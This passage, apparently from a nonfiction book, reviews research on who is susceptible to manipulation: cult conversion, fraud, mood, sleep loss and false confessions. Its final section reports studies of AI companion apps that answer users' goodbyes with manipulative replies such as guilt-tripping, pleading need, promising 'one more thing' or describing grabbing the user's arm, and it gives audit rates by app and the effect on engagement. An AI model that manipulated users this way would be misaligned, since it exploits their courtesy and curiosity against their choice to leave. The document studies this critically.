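The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society calls this the most often cited model in the history of conversion research. In *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?*, Greil and Rudy (1984) compared it with ten case studies of groups ranging from Hare Krishna to a UFO cult. Seven of the ten studies reported that converts had been under tension, and five clearly reported turning points. Friendship with members was important in eight, and all ten involved either intensive contact with members or, in the UFO cult, a very high level of commitment.

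Greil and Rudy put little weight on the results for tension and turning points. A convert who believes that joining changed her life will naturally see the weeks before it as a turning point, whatever was happening at the time. Many religious groups also teach members to tell their stories as "I was lost, and now I am found". At Crusade House, a fundamentalist Christian household, only the residents who felt they had changed drastically remembered being very tense beforehand. The tension may have led them to change, but feeling greatly changed may also have made their old lives look worse.

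Greil and Rudy suggest trusting converts' accounts of events more than their accounts of feelings. A woman who says she met a group soon after moving to San Francisco is probably right about the move, even if she is wrong that she was miserable there. Bereavement should therefore be easier to study than unhappiness, because other people can confirm the date of a death.

But an event that came before a conversion didn't necessarily cause it. Ullman describes Ruth Ben-David Blau, a Frenchwoman from a Catholic family who had fought in the Resistance. She converted to Judaism in her early thirties, when she was divorced and raising her son alone. She later smuggled an eight-year-old boy out of Israel so that his secular parents could not take him back from his ultra-Orthodox grandparents. Ullman found that Blau's autobiography passed quickly over why she had left Catholicism, so although Blau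 looks like a classic example of someone between attachments, a reader can't tell whether the divorce had anything to do with her conversion.

### How common is upheaval among people who don't convert?

In 1982 Ullman reported that 80% of converts to four religions had been in emotional turmoil beforehand. To tell whether turmoil makes conversion more likely, we also need to know how common it was among people who didn't convert. Suppose 1,000 students attend a recruitment meeting and 100 of them join, of whom 80 had been in turmoil. If 720 of the 900 who didn't join had also been in turmoil, then students in turmoil were no more likely to join than the others.

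| | If turmoil is just as common among the others | If turmoil is half as common among the others |
|---|---|---|
| Joiners who had been in turmoil | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Others who had been in turmoil | 720 of 900 | 360 of 900 |
| Share of students in turmoil who joined | 10% | 18% |
| Share of the remaining students who joined | 10% | 4% |

Turmoil makes no difference in the middle column, but students in turmoil are about five times as likely to join in the right-hand column. A researcher who interviewed only the joiners would get the same 80% in both cases.

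Several studies of cults lack a comparison group. In one, 95% of parents whose children had joined a group recalled at least one stressful event in the preceding year, such as a broken romance, a death or a failure at college. But the researcher had no figure for young people who hadn't joined, and most people of that age could probably name a similar event.

The sociologist Max Heirich did use a comparison group when he studied people who had become involved in the Catholic Pentecostal movement. Many told him that they had been under a lot of stress, but Greil and Rudy report that a matched sample of people outside the movement did not differ from them significantly. Many recruits to Christ Communal Organization, a group of "Jesus People", had also felt tense before joining, but James Richardson and his colleagues thought that most young people in the 1960s had too.

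Ullman also interviewed people who had not converted. In *Change of Mind or Heart?* (Ullman, 1979), she reports that the converts described more stressful childhoods and adolescences than the non-converts did, and particularly often had absent fathers or fathers they fought with. The converts often remembered turmoil just before converting, but seldom an intellectual search. In a study of 130 Christian students, Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) likewise found that converts recalled more stress before their conversion than students who were already religious did.

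Heirich's result may differ because joining a movement within one's own church is a smaller step than joining Hare Krishna, or because Ullman's converts had a conversion story to tell and her comparison group didn't. Even if her converts remembered accurately, an unhappy childhood is not a passing state, so her results fit a lasting predisposition at least as well as they fit the view that anyone becomes susceptible after a bad year.

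### Asking the parents

Sirkin and Grellong (1988), in *Cult vs. Non-Cult Jewish Families*, questioned parents rather than converts. They compared 42 families who had consulted a cult clinic in New York with 45 whose children had not joined a cult. Of the parents with a child in a cult, 74% said the child had been openly dissatisfied with some part of life in the year before joining. Of the comparison parents, who described the year before the interview, 38% said the same. The young people who joined had also changed colleges more often, and more often suffered a significant loss, such as a death or the end of a romance.

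Because Sirkin and Grellong chose families according to whether a child had joined, their figures can't show what share of dissatisfied young people join cults. They can give an odds ratio, which compares the odds of having been dissatisfied in the two groups:

(0.74 ÷ 0.26) ÷ (0.38 ÷ 0.62) ≈ 4.6

If the parents remembered accurately and the two sets of families were otherwise alike, dissatisfied young people would have had more than four times the odds of joining.

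Both conditions are doubtful. The young people in cults had joined at 22 on average but were about 29 when the interviews took place, so their parents were recalling a year roughly seven years in the past. Those parents were also trying to make sense of their child's departure, which gave them a reason to search their memories for warning signs. The comparison parents only had to recall the past twelve months. Many of them came from Jewish community organisations, and their families may have been more settled to start with.

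Sirkin and Grellong also couldn't separate recent stress from older problems, because their single measure of vulnerability combined recent loss and dissatisfaction with difficulties in the teenage years and changes of college. Together with measures of family life and spiritual searching, it correctly classified 66 of 86 young people as having joined a cult or not. That is clearly better than guessing, but it doesn't show whether a recent loss made someone who had previously been doing well more likely to join. Parents reported that joiners and non-joiners had similar numbers of friendships, of similar quality, which doesn't support the idea that the joiners had been short of friends.

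### Measuring people before they convert

Hui and colleagues questioned people before any of them converted, so the study did not rely on converts' memories of their lives before conversion. They followed 455 non-Protestants in Hong Kong and Macau for about three years, during which 46 became Protestants. They compared these converts with 92 people of similar age, sex, education and income who did not convert.

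At the start, the converts had not experienced more major life events than the others. The two groups also did not differ in personality or in combined depression, anxiety and stress. The only clear predictor of conversion was the belief that there is just one true religion, which multiplied the odds of converting by about 19, though this estimate is very imprecise because so few people converted. Having religious friends made no detectable difference, which does not fit well with the view that people convert through friendship.

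Hui and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that anyone can become a Christian without a predisposition or a triggering event. When they looked at anxiety alone, the future converts scored higher than the non-converts at the start, by nearly 0.4 of a standard deviation. A comparison of 46 people with 92 has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about half a standard deviation or more, and could easily miss a smaller one.

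The timing of the questionnaires is a bigger problem for studying temporary states. Hui and colleagues measured distress near the beginning and at the end. If a man's wife died in the second year and he converted six months later, the first questionnaire would record him as untroubled. A study like this can find lasting differences but is poorly suited to finding brief ones. The researchers would have needed to ask about distress every few weeks to detect the effect of a bereavement.

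An earlier study they cite, published by Lee Kirkpatrick in 1997, did find that women who were anxious in their close relationships were more likely than other women to convert within the next four years. He found no such pattern among men. Such anxiety is usually fairly lasting, so this finding too fits a predisposition better than a passing state.

Hui and colleagues' second round of measurements gives more support to the relief effect. The converts' stress and anxiety fell more sharply than those of people who stayed outside Christianity or had been Christians all along. Part of the fall in anxiety may have happened anyway, because people who start with high scores tend to drift back towards their usual level. The study also doesn't establish whether the improvement came from new friends, new beliefs or something else. These were ordinary conversions, with no sign of manipulation. At most,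 the results show that belonging to a religious group may relieve distress, which a manipulative group could exploit.

### Life events, loneliness and fraud

Fraud is clearer evidence about manipulation than conversion is, because fraudsters are certainly deceiving people. In the AARP survey, scam victims reported more stressful life events than other people, but they had also encountered more scam attempts. The total number of events also doesn't show which ones mattered, so the survey can't be used to tell whether a death in the family raises the risk more than a divorce or a burst pipe.

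*Is Psychological Vulnerability Related to the Experience of Fraud in Older Adults?* (Lichtenberg, Stickney and Paulson, 2013) used a national survey of about 4,400 older Americans. Among those who were most depressed and whose social needs were least fulfilled, 14% said someone had defrauded them in the past five years, compared with 4.1% of everyone else. The survey measured depression in 2002 and asked about fraud in 2008, so the depression can't simply have been a result of the fraud. But it measured social needs only in 2008, when a fraud might already have damaged someone's friendships.

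The difference between 14% and 4.1% combines exposure with susceptibility. Roughly speaking, for small risks like these:

share defrauded = number of attempts met × chance of giving way to each one

The published figures don't include how often fraudsters approached each group, so the vulnerable group may or may not have been easier to deceive. If fraudsters approached both groups equally often, the vulnerable group was about 3.4 times as likely to fall for each attempt. If they approached the vulnerable group twice as often, it was about 1.7 times as likely, and if they approached it 3.4 times as often, the two groups were equally likely to fall for each one.

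Fraudsters can find people in difficulty. A death notice in a local newspaper often names the surviving husband or wife, and in the experiment described earlier, an invented widow attracted online scammers, which suggests that they know whom to look for. People in difficulty may also expose themselves to more attempts. Someone who has lost a job reads more job advertisements, some of them fake, and a widower who joins a dating site will meet swindlers who never contact his married neighbours, even if he is just as shrewd as they are.

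The two surveys by DeLiema and her colleagues come closer to measuring who falls for fraud, because they focused on people fraudsters had already contacted. In both, lonelier people were more likely to have lost money, so loneliness probably makes some people easier to defraud. But the effect looks modest, and both surveys measured loneliness after the fraud.

Distress and loneliness seem to have had different effects at the Unification Church's workshops. Guests in Galanter's study had lower well-being than a matched group outside, but the unhappy and isolated guests in Barker's study tended not to become lasting members. Galanter also found that joiners had fewer outside ties. This doesn't quite contradict Barker's finding, because a cheerful person who has just arrived in a city may have few ties there without being the drifting loner she had in mind. The two findings suggest that "lonely"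 shouldn't be treated as one condition.

Östervall and Wagnsson, in *How Russian Malign Information Influence Exploits Western Loneliness*, extend the argument to propaganda. They draw on research from several fields to argue that loneliness may make people more susceptible to hostile disinformation, partly because it weakens social networks and trust between people. The argument is plausible, but someone who no longer trusts her neighbours might distrust everyone, including strangers online.

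### Sad people can be harder to fool

A large group of experiments found the opposite, that a negative mood made people less gullible and a positive mood made them more so. Joseph Forgas, a social psychologist, reviews them in *Happy Believers and Sad Skeptics?* (2019). The pattern held for judgements of whether claims are true, the effect of misleading information on memory, trust in what other people say, lie detection, and the tendency to see meaning in nonsense.

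In an experiment published in 2008, Forgas and Rebekah East used short films to put people in a happy, neutral or sad mood. The participants then watched recordings of people denying a theft, some truthfully and some not. The sad participants were more sceptical in general and better at catching the liars. Forgas's explanation is that a bad mood signals that something may be wrong, so people look more closely at what is in front of them, whereas a good mood encourages them to rely on what they already assume.

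This is a serious problem for the view that unhappiness of any kind makes people easier to manipulate. It also suggests that the weekend at Camp K, with its volleyball and compliments, may have worked partly by putting guests in a good mood, and that a recruiter might have more success with Beth by cheering her up than by approaching her when she is sad.

Brown, Keefer and McGrew (2019), in *Situational Factors Influencing Receptivity to Bullshit*, studied social exclusion, which is closer to loneliness. They had 375 students play an online ball game with three computer-controlled players, which left out half of the students. The students then rated how profound they found a series of impressive-sounding but empty statements, such as "The future will be an astral unveiling of inseparability". The excluded students felt far more rejected than the included students, but found the statements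 no more profound.

Brown and colleagues then looked for effects that might have cancelled each other out. They report that a threatened sense of belonging made students more receptive to the nonsense, while threatened self-esteem made them less so. But these two feelings were so closely correlated (.82) that it's hard to be confident about their separate effects. Mood had a correlation of −.14 with receptivity, and a higher mood score meant a happier student, so unhappier students were slightly more receptive. They also state the opposite, that lower mood reduced receptivity, which would agree with Forgas.

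The strength of an emotion may affect people's vulnerability to fraud more than whether it is pleasant. Katharina Kircanski and her colleagues (2018), in *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults*, tried to provoke strong emotions in people before showing them misleading advertisements. Among those whose emotions changed as intended, strong feelings, whether positive or negative, increased their intention to buy compared with a calmer state. A quietly sad person may therefore examine an offer more carefully than a frightened or excited one.

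### Is a sad film anything like grief?

Forgas's experiments measured the effect of a mild mood that probably wore off within the hour. Participants were otherwise in their usual condition and had only the task to attend to. Forgas limits his prediction to situations that require close attention to information. A grieving person may feel the same alarm and still be unable to concentrate, especially after several nights of poor sleep.

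Most laboratory tasks also offer participants nothing they badly want. A sad student who spots a liar on video loses nothing, but a widow who decides that a medium is a fraud gives up the chance of hearing from her husband, and a lonely man who decides that his new girlfriend is an invention loses her. If relief from distress draws people in, an experiment that offers no relief won't detect that effect. Forgas's laboratory results still show that sadness by itself needn't make people credulous, so anyone who blames grief has to explain what else about it makes people easier to manipulate.

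The evidence on grief itself is thin. Sirkin and Grellong counted deaths together with broken romances, and the AARP figures combine many kinds of trouble. None of the studies described here followed bereaved people and a similar group who had lost nobody, exposed both to the same attempt at manipulation and counted how many gave way. Using a real fraud would be cruel, but a researcher could send both groups a harmless fake phishing email, as George and colleagues did with their students, and repeat it a year later to see whether any difference had faded.

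A study of that kind would also need careful timing. In the first weeks after a death, relatives often visit and help with the paperwork, so a bereaved person may have more people than usual to ask for advice. The loneliness may come months later, when the visits have stopped. If so, Beth could have been harder to recruit in the week of the funeral than in the autumn, when everyone assumed she was over it.

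## Experiments on sleep loss and resistance to pressure

Sleep loss is easier to study than grief because researchers can assign it at random. A study of grief has to compare bereaved people with others who may have differed from them beforehand. In a sleep experiment, a psychologist can keep randomly chosen students awake all night, let the others sleep, and put the same pressure on everyone in the morning. The two groups should contain much the same mix of gullible and sceptical people, so a clear difference in how many give way is very probably due to the missing sleep. Such an experiment can show whether a bad night makes people easier to lead, but not whether a particular person has always been easily led.

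### A false accusation after a night awake

*Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with 88 students at Michigan State University. On their first visit, the students worked at a laboratory computer that warned them never to press the Escape key, because this could lose valuable data. A researcher watched them, and the key is in the top corner of the keyboard, where few people would hit it by accident. About a week later, the students came back at ten in the evening, saw the warning again and did more tasks. Half then went to bed in the laboratory for eight hours, while staff kept the other half awake.

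In the morning each student read a statement about their time in the laboratory, supposedly written by a staff member. It included the false claim that the student had pressed the Escape key on their first visit and compromised the data. The researchers asked the students to tick a box confirming that the statement was accurate and type their name underneath. They showed the statement again to anyone who refused and repeated the request.

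| | Students who slept | Students who stayed awake |
|---|---|---|
| Signed at the first request | 8 of 44 (18%) | 22 of 44 (50%) |
| Signed at the first or second request | 17 of 44 (39%) | 30 of 44 (68%) |

The odds of signing at the first request were 4.5 times higher for the sleepless students. Odds are the number who signed divided by the number who refused:

(22 ÷ 22) ÷ (8 ÷ 36) = 4.5

At the first request, 2.75 times as many sleep-deprived participants as rested ones signed, and about 1.8 times as many had signed once the researchers had asked twice. The figure of 4.5 is a ratio of odds, not of the number of people who signed, and it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 11.8.

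Students weren't assigned to sleep or stay awake entirely at random. They picked a date for their overnight visit without knowing which nights were the sleepless ones, and found out at about eleven that evening. One student then left because he or she had hoped to stay up and study for an exam. People who choose one night may differ from people who choose another, but such differences seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

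The sleepless students didn't sign simply because they had stopped reading. Earlier that morning, they had picked out what they had done in the laboratory from a list that included impossible items, such as drinking a beer. Only two of the 88 failed, and leaving them out didn't change the result. Mood doesn't seem to explain the result either, since students who signed and students who refused reported similar feelings. A passing state can apparently weaken people's resistance without making them sad.

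### How much thinking style mattered

On the first visit the students had also answered three puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Frenda and colleagues took these quick wrong answers as a sign of an impulsive thinking style.

Sleep loss made more difference to the impulsive students. The odds ratio for this interaction was 3.0, with an interval from 1.1 to 8.0, so the effect is probably real but could be slight or very large. Thinking style on its own had an odds ratio of 1.5, which fell just short of statistical significance. The interaction resembles the diathesis–stress model, in that someone who tends to go with her first answer may resist pressure well enough until she loses sleep.

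These figures partly support both the state view and the trait view. Nearly two in five well-rested students signed a false statement about themselves, and almost a third of the sleepless ones refused twice. If losing sleep never makes anyone harder to persuade, it determined whether about 30% of the students signed, and the rest would have signed or refused whether or not they had slept.

David Funder and Daniel Ozer's method converts experimental results into correlations, which can be compared with those from personality tests. The correlation for a night awake is about .34 for the first request and .30 for both, close to the .30 that Walter Mischel considered the ceiling on how well traits predict behavior. So losing a whole night's sleep mattered about as much as the better trait measures usually do. Sleep loss would probably explain less in ordinary life, because most people get some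 sleep but less than eight hours.

### Morning people at night

Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, still call the experimental evidence on false confessions preliminary. Besides Frenda's experiment, they cite one published two years earlier, Scherr, Miller and Kassin's *Midnight Confessions* (2014), which varied the time of day and deprived nobody of sleep. The researchers randomly assigned 34 "larks", who are most alert early in the day, and 26 "owls", who are most alert late, to be questioned at either 7:30 in the morning or 7:30 in the evening. They had wanted more extreme hours, but the ethics board refused.

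The interviewer asked each student about 20 misdeeds, such as shoplifting or driving drunk. A student who denied one had to answer 32 tedious follow-up questions, which took about seven minutes. Each admission raised the chance of having to meet a police officer some weeks later. Students could avoid the follow-up questions by admitting to misdeeds and risking trouble later, much like a suspect who confesses to go home.

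Owls admitted to an average of 13.7 misdeeds in the morning and 9.4 in the evening. Larks admitted to 8.3 in the morning and 10.4 in the evening, though that difference wasn't quite significant. If the pattern holds up, even people who have slept normally may be easier to pressure at their sleepiest hour, whether by a detective or by a chatbot late at night.

But nobody knows which of these admissions were true. A night owl interviewed at 7:30 a.m. might have been more honest than usual because lying took too much effort. The students also made more admissions in the second half of the interview, which Scherr and colleagues attribute to fatigue. However, the questions always came in the same order. Although the behaviors in the two halves were about equally serious, more students may have done those in the second, which included not wearing a seat belt and underage drinking.

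In another experiment, mildly sleep-restricted people gave about 7% less information when first asked about past crimes and felt less motivated to remember, according to preliminary results from Krizan reported in Sleep Review. This contradicts the old assumption that keeping people awake makes them reveal more. It doesn't necessarily contradict Frenda's result, because recalling an old crime in detail takes more effort than signing a prepared statement, which takes a few seconds.

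### Suggestibility scores and borrowed memories

Mark Blagrove, a psychologist at Swansea University, gave sleep-deprived people the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale, which counts how often a person goes along with misleading questions and how often they change their answers after criticism. In Blagrove, Cole-Morgan and Lambe's *Interrogative suggestibility* (1994), sleep-deprived people went along with no more misleading questions than rested people, but changed more answers after the examiner told them they had made mistakes.

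Changing answers after criticism looks like giving in to pressure, but Blagrove and colleagues thought sleep loss had made people's performance more variable. Someone who is half guessing will give different answers the second time whether or not anyone criticises her, and every change adds to her score. Asking sleep-deprived people the same questions twice without criticism would show how much of the shifting is random.

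In a later study, *Effects of sleep loss on confidence-accuracy relationships for reasoning and eyewitness memory* (2000), Blagrove and Akehurst kept 48 people awake for longer, between 29 and 50 hours, and compared them with 45 who had slept. The sleepless group were more suggestible and remained confident in the answers they had taken from the examiner. Blagrove and Akehurst concluded that they believed the suggestions and weren't just being agreeable.

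The same people underestimated how well they had done on reasoning tests, so they weren't overconfident about everything. A tired customer might doubt her arithmetic but feel quite sure that the salesman had mentioned a refund. Repeating a leading question also made both rested and sleepless people more confident in answers that followed the suggestion.

*Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* (Lo, Chong and colleagues, 2016) tested how sleep loss affects memory for a witnessed event. Young people in Singapore saw photographs of a car break-in and a robbery. Forty minutes later they read an account of both crimes that contradicted the photographs on 24 details. After another twenty minutes they answered questions about the crimes and were told to rely only on the photographs.

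The table compares people who had lost sleep with groups who had spent eight hours a night in bed, or nine for the adolescents. The effect is how much more often the people who had lost sleep gave the false details, in standard deviations.

| Participants | Time in bed | Effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults, average age 22 | None for one night | 0.99 | Yes |
| Young adults, average age 22 | 5 hours for seven nights | 0.53 | No |
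| Adolescents aged 15–19 | 5 hours for seven nights | 0.58 | Yes, narrowly |

A week of short nights had almost the same size of effect on adolescents and young adults. The adolescents' result reached significance largely because there were more of them. With only 20 young adults in each group, the researchers could easily have missed an effect of that size, so it would be wrong to conclude that short nights affect only teenagers.

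Lo and colleagues then asked participants where each answer had come from. On a stricter measure, which counted a false detail only if the person also said it had been in the photographs, sleep loss made no significant difference in either age group. The sleep-deprived participants repeated more of the false account, but the experiments didn't clearly show that they remembered seeing what it described.

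Losing sleep does not increase every kind of false memory. In a common test, people study a list of related words, such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and later recall a word that fits the theme but wasn't there. Mak, O'Hagan and Horner (2023), in *A registered report testing the effect of sleep on DRM false memory*, found more of these errors after sleep, along with better memory for the words on the list.

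### Why tired people might give way

One popular explanation is that self-control draws on a limited supply, and psychologists call the depletion of that supply ego depletion. On this theory, each refusal uses up some of a suspect's self-control until she can no longer refuse, and a sleep-deprived suspect starts with less self-control.

The ego-depletion effect has not replicated well. In 2016 a project led by the psychologist Martin Hagger ran the same experiment in 23 laboratories, with more than 2,000 participants, and found an effect close to zero. Another project, led by Kathleen Vohs, tested more than 3,500 people in 36 laboratories and reported a similarly tiny effect in 2021.

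Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, tested the theory in interviews like Scherr's. In the larger of two experiments, with 486 students, some first worked on unsolvable anagrams, which should have drained their self-control. They admitted to no more misdeeds than the others. The researchers suggest that the anagrams may have been too weak to deplete anyone. That's possible, but the theory becomes hard to test if every negative result is blamed on a weak task.

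They did find that students gave up on the anagrams sooner after the pressured interview. Across both experiments, these students spent about 8.5 minutes on the anagrams, compared with 10.9 minutes for students who had an ordinary interview. But someone who has just sat through a dull and unpleasant interview may quit a hopeless puzzle because she is fed up.

Sleep loss can weaken judgement without any such supply running out. In Lo's experiment with adolescents, those who had short nights had about 20 lapses of attention in a ten-minute reaction test, compared with fewer than three for the others. When Lo and colleagues controlled for these lapses, the effect on false details was no longer significant. The effect remained among the adults who had missed a whole night, so inattention may explain part of it but is unlikely to explain all of it.

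Poor memory explains some of the experiments better than others. Lo's participants were already short of sleep when they saw the photographs, and Lo and colleagues think the participants probably never took the scenes in properly. Failing to take in events can't be why Frenda's students signed, because the offence supposedly happened a week earlier, before anyone had missed a night's sleep. The sleepless students may still have found it harder to remember that visit, and few people could be sure of every key they pressed a week ago. The idea that tired people confuse the *source* of a memory has less support, given the result on Lo's stricter measure.

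The remaining possibility is that Frenda's students wanted to go to bed. They saw the statement just before leaving, and signing it was the quickest way to get out. Krizan and Curran argue that an intense wish for rest conflicts with resisting repeated questions, so a tired suspect may comply to escape. This would also explain why Krizan's tired interviewees said less.

The wish to finish is probably the best explanation of the signatures, though Frenda's experiment didn't test it. A researcher could do so by requiring anyone who signed to complete six pages of forms, while letting anyone who refused leave at once. If sleepless students then signed less often than rested ones, the wish to finish would explain most of the original result. It doesn't explain Blagrove and Akehurst's finding that sleepless people were confident in answers they had taken from others, so sleep loss may well act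 in more than one way.

### From the laboratory to the retreat

Frenda's participants were students aged 18 to 23 who did not know what would happen if they signed. A murder suspect has far more reason to resist. Krizan and Curran mention Danial Williams, an American sailor who falsely confessed to a murder between five and six in the morning, after eleven hours of interrogation. His case shows that high stakes don't always protect people, but we can't separate the effect of tiredness from that of eleven hours of accusation. Farrugia (2025), in *False Confessions*, counted 230 studies of the subject, of which 130 were experiments and only 11 analysed real cases or interrogations.

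Signing a statement is also different from changing a belief. People who confess to crimes usually describe how they committed them, but Frenda's students gave no account of how they had come to press the key, and the researchers told them the truth straight afterwards. Asking them again after a night's sleep would have shown whether they stood by what they had signed. Lo and colleagues likewise leave open whether catching up on sleep would undo the false memories. If tiredness makes people susceptible only temporarily, a person who has since rested should resist the next attempt as well as she did before, but she might still face the consequences of a statement she signed, or hold a belief she formed, while exhausted.

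Keeping newcomers up late could plausibly lead more of them to agree to stay another week. But the best evidence concerns a whole night without sleep, and a busy retreat more typically involves several short nights. Eileen Barker found no sleep deprivation at the Unification Church workshops she studied, so sleep loss can't explain why about a tenth of the guests joined. Geri-Ann Galanti wasn't short of sleep at Camp K either.

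Lack of sleep could matter more once someone has joined a group. Amy, the woman Barker knew who later took part in an attempted hijacking, slept little after she moved in with her group, but she was under so many other pressures that we can't tell how much the lack of sleep contributed.

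## Do the tactics of AI companions work on ordinary users?

An AI companion can influence its users only through conversation, since it can't keep them awake or confine them to a retreat. That makes companions useful for testing who is susceptible to manipulation, because researchers can show the same message to hundreds of adults who are free to leave and weren't selected for being vulnerable. If the message works on many of them, that is evidence against the view that manipulation works only on an unusual few.

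### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied the moment when users say they are leaving. They first found that nearly a quarter of users on three companion apps said goodbye before leaving, although they could have just closed the app.

The researchers then held 1,200 conversations on six popular apps, 200 on each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, played the user for four exchanges. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of them separately judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they almost always agreed.

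On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Julian De Freitas, who led the research at Harvard Business School, says in the Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) that the team had expected far fewer. The sixth app, Flourish, a mental health and wellness app, produced no manipulative replies, so a chatbot can be companionable without them.

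The audit doesn't establish where the tactics come from. Companies may have asked for them, or the models may have learned them in training. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters chosen at random, and a character written as possessive may well produce possessive replies. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long acquaintance with the user.

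### What happened when adults tried to leave

To find out whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 1,161 adults from an online research panel. The participants chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, which they knew was an AI. They then picked a goodbye to send, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. After the reply, participants could end the conversation with a prominent button or continue for up to ten more minutes.

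For each tactic, the table gives its share of the manipulative replies in the audit, how long participants in the experiment stayed after saying goodbye, and how many messages they sent. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share in the audit | Average stay | Average messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
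| Emotional neglect | Pleads with the user not to go, because the companion needs her | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | Objects that the user hasn't answered a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | Promises "one more thing" before the user goes | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint | Describes the companion grabbing the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
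| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral goodbye | Wishes the user a peaceful day | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |

All five tactics kept people talking longer than the neutral goodbye did. The promise of one more thing raised engagement the most, by up to 14 times, partly because people sent hardly any messages after a neutral goodbye. Converted into correlations, as David Funder and Daniel Ozer did with the classic experiments on situations, the effect on time is about .45 for that promise and .19 for the plea of need. The promise had a slightly larger effect than being in a hurry had on whether people stopped to help a stranger.

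An average doesn't show how many people a tactic worked on, which was also the difficulty with the Unification Church's joining rate. A handful of participants who chatted on for ten minutes could raise the figure for the whole group. For the strongest tactic, however, the published results rule this out. If only a few people had replied, the number of messages would have varied more from person to person than it did. The average was 3.60 and the standard deviation, which measures that variation, was 3.55. Together they set a minimum for the share of people who sent at least one message:

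3.60² ÷ (3.60² + 3.55²) = 51%

At least half of the participants replied to the promise of one more thing. At most 23% replied to the neutral goodbye, since the average was 0.23 messages and everyone who replied sent at least one. Half of a general sample is far too many people to be an unusual few.

The figures for the other four tactics are less decisive. For each tactic, the researchers later read 50 conversations in which the participant had written back, so at least about a quarter of each group replied. That minimum is barely above the largest share that could have replied after a neutral goodbye, and a small, very responsive group could account for the difference.

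### Curiosity, anger and good manners

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry or guilty they had felt when Jessie's reply arrived, and how much they had wanted to keep chatting for enjoyment. Curiosity helped explain why replies that promised one more thing kept people talking. Anger helped explain why the manipulative replies drew more messages and more words, but not why people stayed longer, probably because an annoyed person sends a quick retort and leaves. One participant wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. These explanations are less certain than the effects themselves, because the researchers assigned the replies at random but not the feelings.

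In the conversations the researchers read, 43% of participants replied politely, 31% replied out of curiosity, and 15% replied with irritation or discomfort. Three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. One person, after reading that Jessie had grabbed them by the arm, offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

Nearly everyone has the sensible habit of answering a person who speaks to them as they leave. A tactic that exploits this habit can work on users who are neither lonely nor gullible. The gullibility questionnaires reflect a different view of susceptibility, because they ask about failings.

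The most effective reply may not have been manipulation. A user who stays to hear what the chatbot promises to say has responded to a reason if it is worth hearing, and has been deceived if the promise is empty. The experiment can't separate these cases, because the neutral reply closed the conversation while the promise invited an answer. A fairer comparison would be with a chatbot that makes a useful last remark outright and lets the user go.

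### What the tactics cost the company

In another of the experiments, 1,137 adults chosen to match the US population read a short exchange on an invented companion app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the plea of need and 74 after the restraint. People who read either of the last two replies were also more willing to warn others about the app and to hold the company legally responsible.

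The promise of one more thing had a score of 43 for leaving the app, which was not significantly different from the score for the neutral goodbye. A company might therefore drop the clumsiest tactics because they displease customers, but still be free to use the one that works best.

In Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, De Freitas attributes this to people not being very good at detecting the tactic. But the participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, so they seem to have noticed something without minding enough to give up the app. A later summary of the research by De Freitas (2026), also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, adds that people who perceive manipulative intent are less inclined to stay in the conversation out of curiosity. Recognising the tactic apparently gives some protection, though Geri-Ann Galanti recognised love bombing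 at Camp K and still enjoyed it.

### Does the user have to be lonely or attached?

The length of the chat was the only part of participants' experience before the goodbye that the researchers varied. In an experiment with 1,160 adults, again matched to the US population, the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of chatting as after fifteen. The paper's main analyses do not test whether loneliness or personality changed the effect. The tactics clearly work on people who were not selected for loneliness, but they might still keep lonely users chatting much longer than others.

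De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, predicts that attachment will make an AI companion harder to leave. A user who turns to it for comfort loses that comfort when she leaves, and if its messages express distress, she also has to abandon someone who seems to need her. De Freitas suggests that leaving may be hardest for adolescents and for older people who have lost relatives or pets and have nobody left to look after.

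The experiment with Jessie gives this theory little support. Guilt did not explain why people stayed, and pleading need kept them for the shortest time of the five tactics. But the theory is about people who have a relationship with their companion, and the participants had spent only 15 minutes with Jessie.

Attachment seems to grow with use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 44% of participants chose to spend extra time at the end of the study saying goodbye to their AI, and they reported more distress at the separation than those who did not. People were more likely to say goodbye after a month of use than after a single session, although the researchers did not randomly assign them to the two studies. The paper did not test De Freitas's prediction, because nobody tried to stop the participants from leaving.

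### Is an extra minute and a half a harm?

A company could reply that all this is trivial. The best tactic kept people for 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye. Suppose a user says goodbye once a day, receives that reply 37.4% of the time and never gets used to it. Over a year she would lose:

365 × 0.374 × 82 seconds ≈ 3 hours

Even this is probably too high, since most manipulative replies in the audit used weaker tactics.

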